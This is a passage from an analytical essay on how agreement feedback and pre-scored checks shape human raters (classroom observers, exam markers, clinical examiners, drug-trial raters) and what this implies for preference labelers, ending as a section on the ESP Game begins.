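Another experiment did use agreement scores. *The Effects of Feedback on Observer Reliability*, which appears to describe work that Wildman credits to DeMaster, Reid and Twentyman (1977), had observers code in pairs. Some pairs learned how often they agreed with each other and how often they agreed with the answer key, others learned only how often they agreed with each other, and the rest received no feedback.

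| Feedback | Agreement with partner | Agreement with answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Rose | Rose |
| Partner score only | Rose | Fell |
| None | Fell | Fell |

This observer study comes closest to the situation of a labeler who can see her agreement score. People who saw only how well they matched a partner got better at matching the partner but worse at the task. Anyone judging the pair by its agreement would have thought the feedback was helping.

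The experiment doesn't show how partners came to agree. Each may have tried to predict the other, or they may have slipped into a shared habit, such as ignoring whispers, without noticing. Either would raise the partner score and lower accuracy. The experiment also leaves unclear how much harm the partner score did, because accuracy fell without any feedback too. The partner score may only have failed to prevent a decline that the answer key did prevent.

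Adding a score against the key solved the problem for these pairs. Preference comparisons often have no answer key, so a project that shows labelers how well they match each other gives them only the equivalent of the partner score.

### Partners and supervision

Kent and O'Leary returned to the subject with two colleagues to test which features of an ordinary check inflate agreement (Kent, Kanowitz and colleagues, 1977, *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*). In their experiment, three groups of four observers coded classroom videotapes for 22 days. They found that agreement rose considerably under each of three conditions: when observers knew when they would be checked and by whom, when no experimenter was in the room to prevent cheating, and when the researchers compared observers within a group instead of across groups.

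Observers agreed more when they were unsupervised, presumably because they could compare notes or alter an entry. Labelers who work at home and share a group chat could easily do the same, so high agreement doesn't necessarily mean they worked carefully.

Wildman's study of 16 students shows that agreement within a group can hide differences between groups. Half of the pairs learned the code from a trainer, and the other half worked out their own interpretation of the same manual. Both halves averaged 66% agreement, but the pairs with a trainer recorded significantly more disruptive behavior, so the two halves were interpreting the code differently. Students also agreed more with their own partner (70%) than with members of other pairs (62%), even when all had trained the same way.

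Wildman quotes O'Leary and Kent's earlier warning that such differences are large enough to distort a study if one group of observers watches the treated children and another watches the untreated ones. The differences are also too unstable to correct afterwards with a fixed adjustment. The same could happen to preference data if one team of labelers judges medical questions and another judges poems. The company could mistake a difference between the teams' habits for a difference between the subjects. Having people from both teams label some of the same items, without discussing them, would reveal the problem.

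Nearly all of these experiments are about 50 years old and very small, with between two and 18 observers each. Two overlapping groups of researchers, one around Reid and one around O'Leary and Kent, ran most of them, and Wildman thanks Kent for helping design hers. Twenty-two days of coding show fairly precisely how the participants behaved but give a poor estimate of how much people vary, which matters because Asch's students differed so much from one another. A replication with a few hundred labelers could easily find a different average effect. Still, the basic finding that observers match the person they expect to check them does not depend on 1970s technology.

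### Covert checks, random checks and longer training

If observers behave differently when they know they are being checked, the obvious remedy is to check them covertly. This is hard in a living room, where everyone can see a second observer, but easy with videotape and even easier with labeling software that can hide its gold items. Covert checks give a more accurate estimate of everyday work, and they leave the labeler with no particular person to match.

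Researchers have also hoped that random checks would keep people careful all the time. Taplin and Reid took this idea from research on quality control and workplace supervision. Their result was disappointing but not conclusive, because groups of six can reveal only large differences, and the students expected a check some time after the project ended. A labeler who could lose her job next week might react more strongly.

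But for matters of taste, random checks that succeed in preventing carelessness could make conformity worse. The observers in the spot-check group did their best on two days and relaxed on the others. If any item might be checked, labelers feel pressure to conform across the whole dataset. Hiding the checker's identity doesn't fully solve this, because a labeler can still guess what most people would say.

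A labeling company could covertly check for this by repeating Romanczyk and colleagues' design. Two reviewers, one known to favor short responses and the other long ones, would judge the same comparisons as the labelers. The company would tell each labeler to expect a check from one of the two. If labelers' choices moved toward those of the reviewer they were told about, the company would know that its checks were changing the preferences it collected, and by roughly how much.

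Better training seems to help with drift. In *Coding of Interactions*, a study from the University of Oregon's Child Research Laboratory, eight people completed a 150-hour program and then met the project director every week to discuss unusual cases and get feedback on their work. Later covert checks showed no decline in agreement compared with overt ones. This counts against the idea that people always slacken when they think they are alone, though eight observers are too few to rule out a modest decline. Weekly discussions also help a group settle on shared conventions, which raises agreement. The meetings are meant to do this when observers code children's behavior, but with preference labelers they could remove real differences of opinion. Covert checks would not reveal this, because the labelers would have adopted the group's view even when working alone.

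Researchers still use the practices that these experiments cast doubt on. For *Using Heart Rate and Behaviors to Predict Effective Intervention Strategies for Children* (2024), coders had to reach 80% agreement on three consecutive classroom videos and in two live observations before they could work independently. Reid's observers met a similar requirement before their accuracy fell. *Chaining Differential Reinforcement of Compliance and Functional Communication Training* (2025) went further by having a second observer record about 55% of sessions on average, and reports 96% agreement. The experiments by Romanczyk, Kent and their colleagues suggest that agreement would have been lower in the remaining sessions if the observers knew who the second person was and when that person was recording.

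## Exam markers monitored with pre-scored scripts

Exam boards check people's judgments against an answer key on a far larger scale than the observer studies did. In the summer of 2025, students in England produced more than 17 million exam scripts, which were marked under about 73,000 examiner contracts, according to Ofqual (2025), England's exams regulator. The boards want every examiner to apply the same standard, because a student's grade should not depend on who marks the paper. A marker who asks what mark the chief examiner would give is therefore doing her job properly. But markers can match the key without marking any better, and some ordinary exam procedures make them seem to agree more than they do.

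### How Scotland monitored its markers

The Scottish Qualifications Authority (SQA) ran Scotland's school exams until Qualifications Scotland took over. SQA's *National Qualifications 2025 Appointee Procedural Handbook* (2025) explains how it monitored people who marked scanned scripts on a computer. Before marking began, senior markers picked out some real scripts and agreed on a "definitive" mark for each, and the principal assessor for the subject had the final say. They used these scripts for three purposes:

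- Practice: each marker scored about four scripts, then compared her marks with the definitive ones and read comments explaining them.
- Qualification: she scored up to eight more, and could start work once five were within tolerance, meaning close enough to the definitive mark. If she missed on the first three, or on three of the first four, the software put her "on hold" until her team leader had discussed the problem with her.
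- Seeding: after that, about one in every 20 scripts was a "seed" with a definitive mark, and it looked like any other script. If she missed the tolerance on a seed, the software put her on hold and messaged her team leader.

A seed is a gold item that leaves some room for disagreement. The tolerance for a whole paper was usually 2% to 3% of the marks, and wider in subjects that needed more judgment. When senior markers set the tolerance for a practice or qualification script, SQA advised them to consider how much they had disagreed about it themselves. This advice did not apply to seeds, which all had the same tolerance. Labeling projects could copy the advice, since an answer key alone doesn't show how hard it was to agree on the answers.

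Team leaders also checked at least one in 20 of each marker's ordinary scripts. SQA could withdraw a marker who kept missing the standard, and it graded markers every year. An A meant marking to the standard, a B meant being a little harsh or lenient at times, and a C meant no invitation to mark again, according to *Exploring Perspectives on National Qualification Marker Recruitment, Retention and Experiences* (Whitford, Hill and Green, 2025), a study for SQA. Many markers had little reason to fear a low grade. The education magazine Tes found 20 subjects in which every marker got an A, including one mathematics course with 65 markers.

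Exam boards in England use seeds in much the same way. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), a board may also correct the earlier work of an examiner who marks a seed inaccurately. Staff at Pearson, one of these boards, review reports on examiners' accuracy every day.

The International Baccalaureate, which sets exams for schools around the world, gives its examiners more feedback. Its *Assessment principles and practices* (2020) says that examiners can see the definitive marks and comments after each seed. An examiner who missed the tolerance must study them before continuing, and one who keeps missing it is suspended. The guide states explicitly that the principal examiner decides what the right answer is and everyone else must follow.

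Both organizations prefer typical scripts for these checks. SQA told its senior markers to avoid very uncommon answers, and the International Baccalaureate wants scripts "of a clear standard". As with clear-cut gold items, a competent marker can pass without guessing. But these scripts show little about how markers handle unusual answers, on which markers are more likely to disagree.

*A study of hard-to-mark responses* describes four sources of disagreement that Black and Newton proposed in 2016. Two are mistakes. A marker may not follow the procedure, for instance by skipping a page, or she may misread an answer because she isn't paying attention. The other two can remain however careful she is. She may be unable to tell what the student meant, or the definition of what deserves credit may not settle the case. Checking markers against a key is a good way to reduce the mistakes, but when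 the definition doesn't settle a case, the key contains a decision that could reasonably have gone the other way.

### Markers who disagree with the standard

Whitford and her colleagues surveyed 768 Scottish markers and interviewed 17. One team leader recalled that senior markers had occasionally set the standard by a vote as close as 13 to 12. The team leaders then had to present the result to their markers as a standard nobody was allowed to question.

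A history marker described a meeting at which someone asked why one student's answer had earned a mark and another's had not. The team leader replied that she would have given the mark herself, but the senior team had debated it for an hour and decided against it. She kept her own opinion but applied the group's, which is a very open form of normative influence. This is reasonable in an exam, because students are treated more equally if every marker follows a narrow vote than if each follows her own view. But if a preference project settled a gold item by 13 votes to 12, it would penalize labelers for an opinion that nearly half of its experts shared.

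Another marker had asked her seniors to explain where her interpretation was going wrong, and they couldn't. A marker who doesn't understand the reason for a decision can't apply that reason to new scripts, so the best she can do is predict what her seniors will say next time.

Markers also have practical reasons to avoid a mismatch. SQA pays them per script, and many complained that they had set aside an evening to mark, then spent it waiting for a team leader to reply after a mismatch stopped their marking. Some used the time to reconsider the script that had caused the stop, so markers could evidently identify a seed once their mark failed to match the expected one.

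The survey left out markers with a C grade and anyone SQA had withdrawn, so it provides little evidence about the people the checks affected most.

### Telling markers how they score

Markers learn from seeds how they did on individual scripts. Researchers have also tried giving markers a summary of their scoring, usually covering severity (how harsh a marker is compared with others) and consistency (how steadily she applies her own standard).

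In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) studied feedback given while people were marking essays for the Golden State Examination, a test for students in California. The researchers gave the feedback to "table leaders", who interpreted it and passed it on to the markers. Over five successive periods, the markers' severity drifted toward the average. Feedback may not have been the reason, because the planned comparison with a control condition failed. The researchers attributed the failure to the two conditions not staying separate.

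Catherine Elder and three colleagues gave individual reports to markers of a university writing test in 2005, then had them mark again. Most liked the reports and believed their marking had changed as a result. The markers did become more alike in severity, though some responded much more than others.

The same team then tested an online training program that gave markers feedback much like an agreement score. In *Evaluating rater responses to an online training program for L2 writing assessment* (Elder, Barkhuizen and colleagues, 2007), eight markers scored sample essays and immediately saw the gap between their score and the official one. Agreement improved only slightly overall, and again some markers took in much more of the training than others.

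Ute Knoch, who had worked on both studies, later followed raters of an English test for health professionals over a longer period. She reported in 2011 that the raters again welcomed individual feedback. She found no clear effect on how they rated, so markers' opinions of feedback are a poor guide to whether it changes their marking.

A more recent experiment had a stronger design and found a clearer effect. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, randomly assigned 93 people with no rating experience to receive individual feedback once, twice or not at all. Feedback reduced differences in severity between raters. It also reduced misfit (scores too erratic to fit the statistical model), and this improvement lasted in the group that got feedback once.

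These raters may have changed more than Knoch's because they had less experience. In a study of English-test scoring, Davis (2014) found that experienced teachers were already about as consistent as professional raters before they were trained or saw the scoring guide, though training still made them agree more. Someone who has marked essays for years has her own standard and may be slow to give it up. Many preference labelers are closer in experience to Huang and Chen's beginners.

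These results count against the idea that people conform as soon as they see how they compare. But the markers in these experiments probably had less to lose than a labeler whose job depends on her score. Labelers may also get feedback more often. *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* (Attali, 2020) notes that essay raters rarely receive immediate feedback because preparing it takes too much work, and proposes automatically selecting some of the responses used for feedback. Labeling software can already show the answer to a gold item as soon as the labeler responds.

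None of these experiments shows whether the markers learned the standard or learned to predict the examiner. A marker who learns that she is two marks too harsh can simply add two marks to every essay, much as Wildman's observers moved their threshold. To tell the two apart, researchers would need two examiners with different standards, as in the experiment with classroom observers.

### Playing safe

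A marker can also raise her score by avoiding extreme marks. Suppose essays get a mark from 1 to 4, and a check accepts any mark within one point of the key. A marker who always awards 2 will pass unless the key is 4. If the key is 4 for 10% of essays, she passes 90% of the checks without reading the essays.

Few people would be so blatant, but the same rule also tempts a marker who does read the essays. A mark of 3 is within one point of 2, 3 and 4, while a mark of 4 is within one point of only 3 and 4. So 3 passes whenever 4 would pass, and sometimes when 4 would fail. Imagine that a marker thinks an essay deserves 4, but isn't sure what the key is:

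| Possible key | Her estimate of its probability | If she awards 3 | If she awards 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | 25% | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 15% | Pass | Fail |
| Chance of passing | | 100% | 85% |

If the check required an exact match, the marker would do better to award 4, which has a 60% chance of being right. With a tolerance of one point, she has a reason to award 3 to an essay she believes is a 4. For the same reason, she never needs to award a 1. This makes her record look excellent, but the best and worst students lose out.

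It would take a long time to catch this marker with pre-scored scripts. If one script in 20 is pre-scored, and one in ten of those has a pre-set mark of 4, she sees such a script about once in every 200. Even then, she fails the check only if she gives it a 1 or 2.

Playing safe with middling marks works best on short scales. On a 100-mark paper with a tolerance of three marks, someone who gave every script 50 would pass only when the definitive mark was between 47 and 53. A marker could still play safe on separate questions worth three or four marks each, where an error on one may cancel an error on another. When SQA checked scripts marked on paper, it told senior markers to look for errors that cancel out, because a total can match even when many of the marks within it are wrong.

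Markers seem to avoid extreme scores. In *Rater Effects on Essay Scoring* (2011), George Leckie and Jo-Anne Baird studied records from the system that monitored markers of England's 2008 national writing test for 14-year-olds. They found that markers' scores bunched toward the middle. Unlike Hoskens and Wilson, they found no significant drift in severity over time.

Scores can bunch in the middle even if no marker is choosing them to pass the check, because most essays are middling and an honest marker who is unsure about one has good reason to guess a middle score. Comparing the same markers' scores with and without a tolerance would help separate caution about the check from doubt about the essay.

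A preference labeler can play safe if the question has a middle option, which a choice between A and B lacks. On a five-point scale, she can choose "about the same" whenever she is unsure of the expected answer, and she will usually pass if near misses count as matches. The data would then understate how strongly people prefer one response over another.

### Second markers who can see the first mark

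A second marker is a common safeguard, but it matters a great deal whether she can see the first mark. In 1979 the British researcher Roger Murphy compared how examiners re-marked scripts with the original marks visible and with them removed. The second marks were closer to the original marks when examiners could see the originals.

Tes reports that some exam boards send long essays to two examiners and keep the first mark if the two marks are within tolerance. If the second examiner could see the first mark, a small shift towards it could hide a disagreement. Suppose the first examiner gives an essay 30 out of 50, and the second would give it 36 if she marked it blind. She sees the 30, wonders whether she is being generous, and settles on 33. If the tolerance is three marks, the student gets 30, and nobody learns that the second examiner would have given 36.

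Some exam procedures deliberately show the second examiner the first mark. When a school appeals a result, the International Baccalaureate tells the new examiner to correct errors and not to look for extra marks. This rule is fair, since students shouldn't gain marks just because the new examiner is more generous. But an unchanged mark is only weak evidence that the second examiner would have chosen it herself.

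Reviewers who accept or correct a labeler's answers are also second markers of this kind. If a reviewer accepts 95% of a labeler's answers, the labeler has probably avoided obvious errors. But the two might have agreed much less often if the reviewer had judged the same comparisons without seeing the labeler's answers.

Another common rule forces agreement more directly. Linacre (2002), in *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement*, describes assessments in which two judges score each piece of work. If they differ by more than one point, a third judge's score replaces whichever original is further from it. Judges who are out of line too often have to retrain and may lose their jobs. Linacre, who develops software for analyzing ratings, argues that this pressures judges to conform to an "imaginary consensus". Each judge has to guess the other's score, as a labeler does when a project compares her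 with her colleagues.

Agreement figures can also rise without any marker changing her mind. Todd Farley, who worked in the American test-scoring industry for about 15 years, wrote in his memoir *Making the Grades* (2009) that supervisors altered scores to make the agreement figures look better. His testimony covers only the places where he worked and doesn't show how common the practice was, but it fits the incentives of a company that has promised its client a certain level of agreement.

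### Scoring machines and independent experts

Linacre also proposed a way to test whether raters agree too much. In Winsteps' *Inter-rater and intra-rater Reliability*, part of the manual for his program Facets, he contrasts "rating machines", which should give identical scores to the same work, with "independent experts", who judge for themselves and should sometimes differ. He expects rating machines to agree more than 90% of the time. In Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, he writes that most schemes for marking essays aim for rating machines, while raters in medicine behave more like independent experts.

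Suppose two markers each have a 60% chance of giving an essay a 3, a 20% chance of giving it a 2 and a 20% chance of giving it a 4. If neither influences the other, the chance that they both give a 3 is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The chance that they both give a 2 is 4%, as is the chance that they both give a 4, so they should agree on 44% of such essays. If they actually agree on 80%, they may be conferring or trying to guess each other's marks. They may also be more consistent than we assumed. If each gave a 3 about 89% of the time, they would agree on roughly 80% of the essays without any influence.

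Facets estimates these probabilities with a Rasch model, in which the chance of each score depends on how good the work is, how difficult the task was and how severe the rater is. Winsteps' *Table 7 Agreement Statistics* gives an example with two raters of different severity. One gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%, and the other with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. Their expected agreement is 2% + 24% + 10%, or 36%. Facets averages the expected agreement over all pairs of raters who scored the same work and compares the result with how often they actually agreed.

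| Observed agreement | Linacre's interpretation |
|---|---|
| Below expected | Raters disagree, usually because they are untrained |
| About as expected | Raters are working independently |
| Somewhat above expected | Normal for trained raters |
| Far above expected | Raters are not independent, and may be under pressure to agree |
| Above 90% | Raters are behaving like a rating machine |

In one set of ratings by 100 raters who varied widely in severity, the model predicted 13.9% agreement, but the actual figure was 18.8%. Linacre attributes the difference to a habit of agreeing with what we think others expect, which we learn as babies and keep even as experts. The data don't establish this, because raters would also agree more than predicted if they all responded to something the model leaves out, such as neat handwriting.

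In another of Linacre's examples, three senior scientists rated seven junior ones on five traits. When he left out one of the three, the other two agreed on 51.4% of their ratings, although the model predicted 25.9%. These two clearly had something in common that the third lacked, but the test can't identify what it was. It could have been friendship, similar training or a shared view of what makes a good scientist.

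Excess agreement also makes results look more precise than they are, because two markers who echo each other provide less information than two who score independently. For a set of essay scores with 29.5% agreement, where the model predicted 21.6%, Linacre recommends multiplying the margins of error by about 1.17, the square root of the ratio of observed to predicted agreement.

Linacre's test is better at catching two raters who echo each other than a whole workforce that has learned to give the expected answer. The Rasch model estimates expected agreement from the raters' own scores, so its prediction should rise when pressure forces all of them to agree. To show what forced agreement does, Linacre made up scores from ten judges for seven pieces of work, in which the scores for any piece differed by at most one point. The model's estimated scale stretched over about 40 logits (each logit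 multiplies the odds by about 2.7), which made the judges seem able to tell pieces of work apart almost perfectly.

Preference projects could use a simpler test, in which labelers repeat some comparisons after a few days. Suppose one labeler picks response A over response B 90% of the time and another picks it 70% of the time. They would repeat their own choices 82% and 58% of the time, an average of 70%, but would agree with each other only 66% of the time. When there are two options, independent labelers can't be expected to agree with each other more often than they agree, on average, with themselves. In the small experiment where people picked the same side 68% of the time, agreement between labelers well above 68% would have been a warning sign of conformity. The repeated items should be hard to remember, because labelers who recall their earlier answers will seem more consistent than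 they are, which would hide some conformity.

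## Clinical raters trained to match an expert consensus

Linacre expected raters in medicine to behave like independent experts, but much of their training aims to bring their scores closer to an expert consensus. Medical schools and drug-trial sponsors show raters how far their scores are from that consensus. Researchers have tested whether this works, but they disagree about whether it is desirable, because two doctors who score the same trainee differently may both have noticed something real.

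### How frame-of-reference training works

The most common method is frame-of-reference training, which psychologists developed for managers who rate employees. It tries to give all raters the same idea of what poor, adequate and excellent performance look like. For people who examine medical students, a session might go like this:

1. The trainer defines each dimension that the raters will score, such as taking a patient's history or communicating clearly.
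2. The trainer gives examples of what a student might do at each level of the scale.
3. The raters watch a recorded consultation and score it on their own.
4. They learn what experts gave it and why, discuss the differences, and try another recording.

Showing raters the experts' scores is a form of agreement feedback, but it comes with reasons, which a running total lacks.

An older method, rater error training, warns people about common rating faults such as leniency and halo, which is letting an overall impression affect every separate score. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training (which resembled the frame-of-reference kind), both or neither, and then had them rate people on videotape. Accuracy training made the ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced halo but did not improve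 accuracy, so those raters had apparently learned to make their ratings look good without judging any better.

### What the meta-analyses measured

*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included more than four times as many studies and found a smaller average improvement of 0.5 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.83 means that the typical trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters, and an effect of 0.5 means about 69%.

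In these experiments, "accuracy" means closeness to what researchers call true scores, which experts set. Usually a few experienced people rate the same recording, then average their scores or talk until they agree. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with a small panel.

The panel's members may not agree much with each other. In *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment*, Edwards, Yeates and colleagues (2025) describe how three panel members set the expected score for a student taking a history from a patient who had returned from traveling. Their first scores ranged from 14 to 17 out of 27, and after discussion they settled on 15. The pass mark was 16, so the official result was a narrow fail, although at least one of the three had initially given the student a passing score.

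Raters could get closer to a panel just by becoming stricter, as Wildman's observers did when they moved their threshold. Roch and colleagues' results suggest that training does more than make raters stricter. It most improved raters' accuracy about specific behaviors and Borman's differential accuracy, which depends on whether a rater puts people in the same order as the experts on each dimension. Subtracting two points from everyone would not change that order. But a rater who had learned to predict the experts' preferences would also get the order right.

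*Rater training*, an experiment in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, tested the parts of the method separately and used a more demanding control group than most earlier work. Repeated practice at rating improved accuracy, and feedback on the practice ratings improved it further. The training content, which explained what to look for, made raters agree more with each other but did not make them more accurate than the control group. The pairs of classroom observers who saw only their partner score showed a similar gap between agreement and accuracy.

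### Trials with doctors

The results look weaker when the raters are practicing doctors. In 2009 Cook and colleagues reported a trial at an American academic medical center with 31 doctors who supervise residents (doctors in specialist training). These supervisors score residents on the mini-CEX, a short form they fill in after watching a resident with a patient. The researchers randomly assigned the supervisors to attend a workshop immediately or later. The workshop covered rater errors, performance dimensions, observation skills and frame-of-reference training. Four weeks afterwards, both groups scored videotaped encounters.

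Cook and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the residents rather than from the raters. The ICC rose from 0.40 to 0.43 in the trained group and from 0.43 to 0.53 in the group still waiting for its workshop. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the workshop did not improve accuracy. Edwards and colleagues point out that the trial had so few raters that it could have missed a moderate benefit.

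Without a control group, the workshop would have looked like a success. Another 21 doctors attended it as well, and across everyone the ICC for scores of real encounters rose from 0.18 in the year before to 0.34 in the year after. But the standard error of measurement, which shows how far a typical score is off, hardly changed. The ICC can be written as

ICC = variance between residents / (variance between residents + error variance)

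If the error variance stays at 1, an ICC of 0.18 requires a variance between residents of about 0.22, and an ICC of 0.34 requires about 0.52. So the whole rise could have come from a more varied group of residents, without any drop in rater error. A labeling team's agreement could improve in the same way if its next batch contained more comparisons with an obvious winner.

The doctors also became more confident in their ratings, from 3.8 to 4.4 on a six-point scale.

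The largest trial so far tested a version of the training closer to the actual exam. Yeates, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability*, recruited 171 examiners from 12 British medical schools. In the exams they normally mark, students move between "stations", where examiners score them on different tasks. The trial used a station about managing asthma. The intervention group scored videos of two students, saw a panel's score and reasons after each, and discussed the differences with other examiners for ten minutes. Then this group and the control group scored two new students at the same station.

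Overall, the examiners' scores varied about as much with the training as without it, but training made a difference for examiners whose scores had started far from the average. On a borderline student, these outliers ended up about 3.0 marks from the group's average if they were trained, compared with 4.7 in the control group. Training also roughly doubled the odds that an examiner would fail this student, which the panel considered the correct decision.

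These results are useful to a medical school, which does not want a weak student to pass because an examiner was generous. But conformity would produce the same results, since the raters who changed their scoring had just learned, partly by talking to their peers, that it was unusual. The panel's consensus on the borderline student was also less firm than its average of 15 suggests, since the 11 experts' scores ranged from 10 to 21.

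Yeates and colleagues measured examiners' confidence by asking how likely they were to score in line with the average of a wider group. Training raised their confidence slightly. An examiner could answer that question well by being good at predicting how most others would score.

*Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of examiner training and found no consistent benefit. In a German experiment with 21 doctors, a 90-minute session made them stricter but no more accurate. In a Japanese experiment with 36 physical therapists, training improved accuracy, except among those who were already accurate, and the improvement lasted a month. In another study, examiners' scores varied more after training. *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity* (Maniar) reports a randomized trial with 47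 surgeons who scored suturing, in which training had no significant effect.

More intensive programs may do better. Edwards and colleagues cite a trial by Kogan and others in which accuracy was 58.1% with training and 49.7% without. The training consisted of six initial hours and three more modules over three months.

Experienced doctors evidently don't give up their own standards just because they see the expected score. But these doctors were volunteers and, like the exam markers in similar experiments, had little to lose by ignoring it.

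### Accepting or dismissing the expected score

Edwards and colleagues interviewed 16 examiners about how they reacted to seeing a panel's score. Those whose own scores were close to it felt reassured. Most of the others were uncomfortable, and dealt with this by either adjusting their standard or deciding that the panel was wrong. They were more likely to adjust if they found the panel credible and its reasons convincing, and if they could discuss the discrepancy. Examiners who were judging something central to their own specialty seemed less likely to adjust.

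Both responses are fairly healthy. An examiner who adjusts because the reasons persuade her has yielded to informational influence, and one who dismisses the panel keeps her own judgment. Unlike the Scottish history team leader, no examiner seems to have given the panel's score while still disagreeing with it. But the interviews were unlikely to reveal this, because they had no consequences and the examiners had no reason to pretend.

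Examiners who got the panel's score before watching the recording tended to watch more passively. One examiner, who had scored first, imagined that seeing the answer would have led her to think "I absolutely agree" without much reflection. Edwards and colleagues therefore recommend that examiners commit to a score before they see the panel's. Writing an answer down similarly made Deutsch and Gerard's students less likely to conform. The study had few examiners, and the interviewer judged how engaged they were, but a labeling program could easily follow the advice.

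### Certifying raters for drug trials

Psychiatric drug trials also depend on raters. The main result of an antidepressant trial, for example, is often the change in a score that clinicians give patients after interviewing them, commonly on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. Before a trial begins, sponsors typically have raters from every clinic score the same recorded interviews, and certify those whose scores are close enough to an expert consensus. During the trial, outside reviewers may check recordings of the raters' own interviews and retrain anyone whose scoring has drifted.

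The psychologist Kenneth Kobak and his colleagues have long argued that scoring a recording is too narrow a test. It shows whether a rater can score an interview someone else conducted, but not whether she asks good questions herself. They developed training in which an expert watches raters conduct interviews and gives them feedback.

Sponsors pay for all this because unreliable ratings hide the effects of drugs. In the standard model, random error shrinks the measured effect:

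measured effect = true effect × √reliability

The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to 1 / (measured effect)², and therefore to 1 / reliability. Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 cuts the number by 22% (0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78), so a trial that needed 300 patients would need about 233.

This assumes that the raters became more reliable by making fewer random errors. If they instead learned to give middling scores to be safe, as exam markers can, patients who improved a lot would get scores closer to those of patients who hadn't, and the drug's measured effect could shrink.

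Evidence from trials is weaker than the formula might suggest. In 2005 Kobak and two colleagues reported that a drug outperformed placebo among patients whose interviews reviewers had judged good, but not among those with poor interviews. This finding concerns interview quality rather than agreement. Patients were not randomly assigned to good or bad interviewers, so the patients or clinics may have differed in other ways.

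Unlike most of the cases so far, drug trials offer a way to test whether training helps raters see who has improved or only makes them agree with each other. Patients receive the drug or the placebo at random, and the raters don't know which. If the drug works, training that helps raters see improvement should make the difference between the two groups' ratings clearer, while training that only increases agreement should not.

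### Error or information

The case for matching the consensus is strongest when the scale defines what is being measured. *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* (2024) describes a new scale for scoring residents' teaching. One item is whether the resident "explicitly encouraged further learning". Before training, the raters' ICC was 0.04, so their scores carried almost no information about the teaching. After training it was 0.64, and exact agreement with an expert had improved by 36%. A rater who gave credit on that item for a friendly tone had misread the scale, and correcting her lost nothing of value.

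In *Teaching raters to see*, Setnik, Park and colleagues (2026) define accuracy as the match between a rater's idea of good performance and the written criteria. They compare rating to other skills that people learn through practice with feedback, but they expect some meaningful differences among experts to remain after training has removed the beginners' mistakes.

Other researchers doubt that these differences are mainly mistakes. Gingerich, Regehr and Eva (2011), in *Rater-based assessments as social judgments*, noted that attempts to remove raters' subjectivity had largely failed, and drew on research into how people form impressions of each other. A doctor who watches a trainee also forms a view of what kind of person she is and why she acted as she did. Gingerich, van der Vleuten and colleagues, in *More Consensus Than Idiosyncrasy*, argue that these views fall into a limited number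 of groups. Several raters may share one view of a trainee while several others share a different one, a pattern that differs from random error.

In a later study, *Inter-rater variability as mutual disagreement*, Gingerich, Ramlo and colleagues (2017) found that doctors with different overall views of a performance rarely disagreed about how to interpret a specific part of it. They concluded that these views are not easily reduced to a single correct judgment plus error.

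Groups of like-minded raters are good evidence that the disagreement has a pattern. But the raters in each group could share a prejudice instead of an insight, so the pattern alone isn't enough to decide whether a school should keep the disagreement.

Whether differences between raters count as error depends on what the scores are for. Edwards and colleagues treat differences between examiners as error because their exam decides whether a student may progress, but they accept that a trainee who wants advice learns more from several points of view. Preference data collected to learn what a population wants are closer to the second case. Thampy and colleagues complain that studies of training seldom say whether they want raters to give the same scores or to reason in the same way. They add that stricter marking after training could mean that examiners either moved closer to the standard or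 suppressed a legitimate judgment.

### Six examiners and two students

An invented example shows how hard it is to tell these apart. Six examiners each give two students a score out of 27, and the pass mark is 16. Student 1 is warm with patients but forgets several questions. Student 2 is mediocre both in warmth and in remembering questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 18, 18, 18, 12, 12, 12 | 15 from all six |
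| Student 2 | 15 from all six | 15 from all six |

The panel also gives both students 15. One interpretation is that three examiners had overlooked the missing questions, three had penalized them too harshly, and training taught all six how much the omissions should count. Another is that three examiners cared more about warmth and three about thoroughness. In that case, their scores before training showed that Student 1 was uneven and Student 2 was not, and the matching scores after training hide that difference.

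A third student, thorough but cold, would help to distinguish the readings. If the same three examiners had also scored this student generously before training, they were simply lenient, and training corrected that. If the pattern had reversed, with those three giving 12 and the others 18, the examiners' scores depended on real qualities of the students.

The school would then need evidence from outside the exam to know whether those qualities matter. It could follow the students into practice and see whether the untrained examiners' scores predicted patients' trust or missed diagnoses better than the panel's score alone. If they did, training removed information. Most of these trials could not show this because they compared examiners with the panel and counted any departure from it as error.

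Neither test shows whether the examiners changed their minds or just changed their scores. To find out, the school would have to ask them to score more students privately, after convincing them that nobody would compare the results with the panel's. Examiners who had learned something would keep using the new standard, while those who had conformed would drift back to 18 and 12.

Student 1's average score was 15 both before and after training. If all six examiners score every student, training doesn't improve the average, and the school loses the information in the examiners' disagreement. If only one examiner scores each student, Student 1 has an even chance of passing before training and no chance afterwards, so the result no longer depends on which examiner the student gets.

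## The ESP Game, in which players scored only by agreeing on a label

In the ESP Game, an online game for labeling images, two strangers saw the same picture and scored only when they typed the same word. Exam markers and clinical raters may try to predict the expected score, but for these players the whole task was to predict what their partner would type. The labels were mostly correct, but a computer could have predicted many of them without access to the picture.

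### Two strangers and one picture

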